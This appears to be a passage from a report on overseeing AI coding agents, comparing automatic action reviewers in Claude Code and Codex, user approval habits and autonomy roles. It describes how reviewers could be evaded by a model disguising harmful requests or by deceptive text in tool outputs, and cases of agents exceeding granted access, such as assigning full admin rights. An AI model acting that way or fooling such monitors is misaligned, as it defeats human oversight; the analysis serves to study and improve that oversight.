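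The arrangement resembles advisory mode from the agent's side, because the agent still has to ask, but it is automatic for the user, because the work continues while the user is at lunch. The silence test should use the user's silence, since the user is responsible for the result.

The two reviewers receive different evidence. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot manipulate it directly. The Codex reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and can make its own read-only checks, which gives it more evidence but also exposes it more to text written to deceive it.

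Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three it stopped for a person, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

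In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer does not guarantee security and would not reliably catch a model hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

Repeated refusals trigger a change of mode or a halt. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and returns to auto mode when the user approves the action. Codex stops the current piece of work after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. If a reviewer blocks 1% of actions, spread evenly, Claude Code will stop for the user after 2,000 reviewed actions, while Codex will carry on because any fifty reviews will include at most one denial. Codex's rule responds only to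 denials that occur close together. Claude Code's limit of twenty also works as a periodic check-in, whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

### What users choose

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined millions of interactions with the company's own products, and Claude itself classified much of the data. Anthropic has good access to the facts, but it also has an interest in how the findings reflect on its products.

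| Measure in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

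Anthropic interprets the table as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from advisory to automatic mode as they gain experience, and supervise the agent. That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Suppose people who approve each action interrupt 1% of turns, because they can answer "no" instead, and people who approve everything automatically interrupt 21%. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% without anyone becoming more watchful. The Decoder also points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

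The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged at least five a day. Such a person may always have been comfortable with automatic approval. Showing that experience itself changes behaviour would require following the same users over time.

The agent also stops on its own. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. A reviewer model can handle permission requests in the user's place, but it can't determine which of two designs the user would prefer.

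These questions may have become rarer since. The study calls stops initiated by the agent an important kind of oversight, but Anthropic's documentation says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The February figures come from a period when users had to choose automatic approval, so new measurements would be needed to describe what people do under the new default.

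### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But users who read every request would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99%, and nobody cites that as evidence of fatigue. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review unless the requests include some planted ones that should be refused.

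Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| Who refused the dangerous command | Cases out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
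| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total only to 89.6%, so adding a human check to the automated one would have made almost no difference on these commands. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests.

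In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a fallible operator let 18 of the 50 bad actions through. An operator who let bad actions through at the testers' rate would miss 39. Requiring approval would then do little except stop the agent when nobody was there to approve its actions.

People who own the code and would suffer from its loss may check more carefully than paid testers with nothing at stake, so 13.6% is probably not the rate in ordinary work. Anthropic also published the figure to justify a change to its own product. Still, the gap is large enough that the result is hard to dismiss for these reasons alone. It would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the test on users' real projects, with harmless planted commands.

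Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they do, manual sessions contain more dangerous work, and part of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the mode.

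Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of them. Some of these rejections are surely requests for a better design, since the option is worded "No, keep planning". The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, but it does show that they read plans and form a view. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it is about what they want, while a permission request interrupts the work and is often about a command they would have to look up. Advisory mode seems to work better when the agent asks the user about the purpose of the work and leaves individual commands to a sandbox or a reviewer.

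Users who find the requests tiresome can also avoid them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had permanently allowed any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A strict advisory setting can therefore lead people to switch it off, leaving the agent with fewer limits than a moderate automatic setting would.

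### Roles and checkpoints

Permission settings apply to one action at a time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, classifies the whole working relationship by which of five roles the user keeps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy.

| User's role | How the work goes | If the user does nothing |
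|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command | Nothing happens |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point | The agent's share goes ahead, the user's waits |
| Consultant | The agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences | The work goes ahead between consultations |
| Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission | Ordinary steps go ahead, risky ones wait |
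| Observer | The agent plans and does everything, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch | Everything goes ahead |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning in the first row than elsewhere in this report. That row is not really advisory, because the agent proposes nothing. Collaborator and consultant also have no clear equivalent among the three modes, because they describe conversations in which the initiative passes back and forth. The roles describe an afternoon's work with an agent better than the silence test does, but the test is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

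The observer role barely fits within automatic mode, and only because the user has an off switch and is watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang do not specify what should happen after someone presses it. Stopping a coding agent is usually safe, because half-finished code can be left on a disk overnight, but it is less safe when the agent is halfway through moving a customer database.

The essay version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has instead of letting it rise with capability. In August 2026, for example, a change to Claude Code's default setting moved new sessions from advisory to automatic mode without requiring a more capable model.

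Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents provides for human approval at checkpoints, which resembles the approver role. Checkpoints should reduce fatigue by asking users fewer questions. But the tester study suggests that this won't be enough, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warned about human approval in October 2026, and their warning would apply to a checkpoint that shows the user only a command. The checkpoint would also have to show the likely consequence in terms the user can judge, such as "this deletes 4,000 customer records and there is no backup".

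### How agents differ from a cockpit aid

CODA may take tasks from a short list, and Auto GCAS performs a single manoeuvre. A coding agent can run almost any command a computer accepts, so nobody can list its tasks beforehand. Anthropic's documentation lists dozens of kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, such as mass-deleting from cloud storage, changing live systems and sending sensitive data outside. Deciding whether a command belongs to one of these kinds takes judgement, unlike a KAoS guard's check against a formal dictionary.

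Some limits exist only in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading its changes until the user withdraws the instruction. The agent cannot lift the limit by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and the software condenses conversations that grow too long, which can remove the sentence that set the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold. Neither PACT nor Patriot has an operating limit that can disappear because a conversation grew too long.

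Permission given in conversation needs interpreting too. "You can force-push" doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. Often the limit is only implied. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action. This didn't require a rule about billing, but it did require comparing the access the role would grant with the access requested.

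Approving each request by hand becomes less practical as a user runs more agents. If each agent needs an approval every five minutes and the user takes thirty seconds to understand and answer each request, ten agents take up all of the user's time. The actual limit would be lower, because requests arrive in clumps and the user has to recall a different task for each one. Agents can also start agents of their own. Claude Code's classifier reviews the task before such a subagent starts, checks its actions as it works, and examines its report at the end, which no user could do for a dozen subagents at once.

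Companies also run agents when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's announcement describes research agents at Nuro that work overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. A cockpit aid can treat a silent pilot as a sign of trouble, but silence is normal for an overnight agent. Human oversight therefore depends on the limits somebody set the evening before and on the review the next day, which comes too late to prevent any action that can't be undone.
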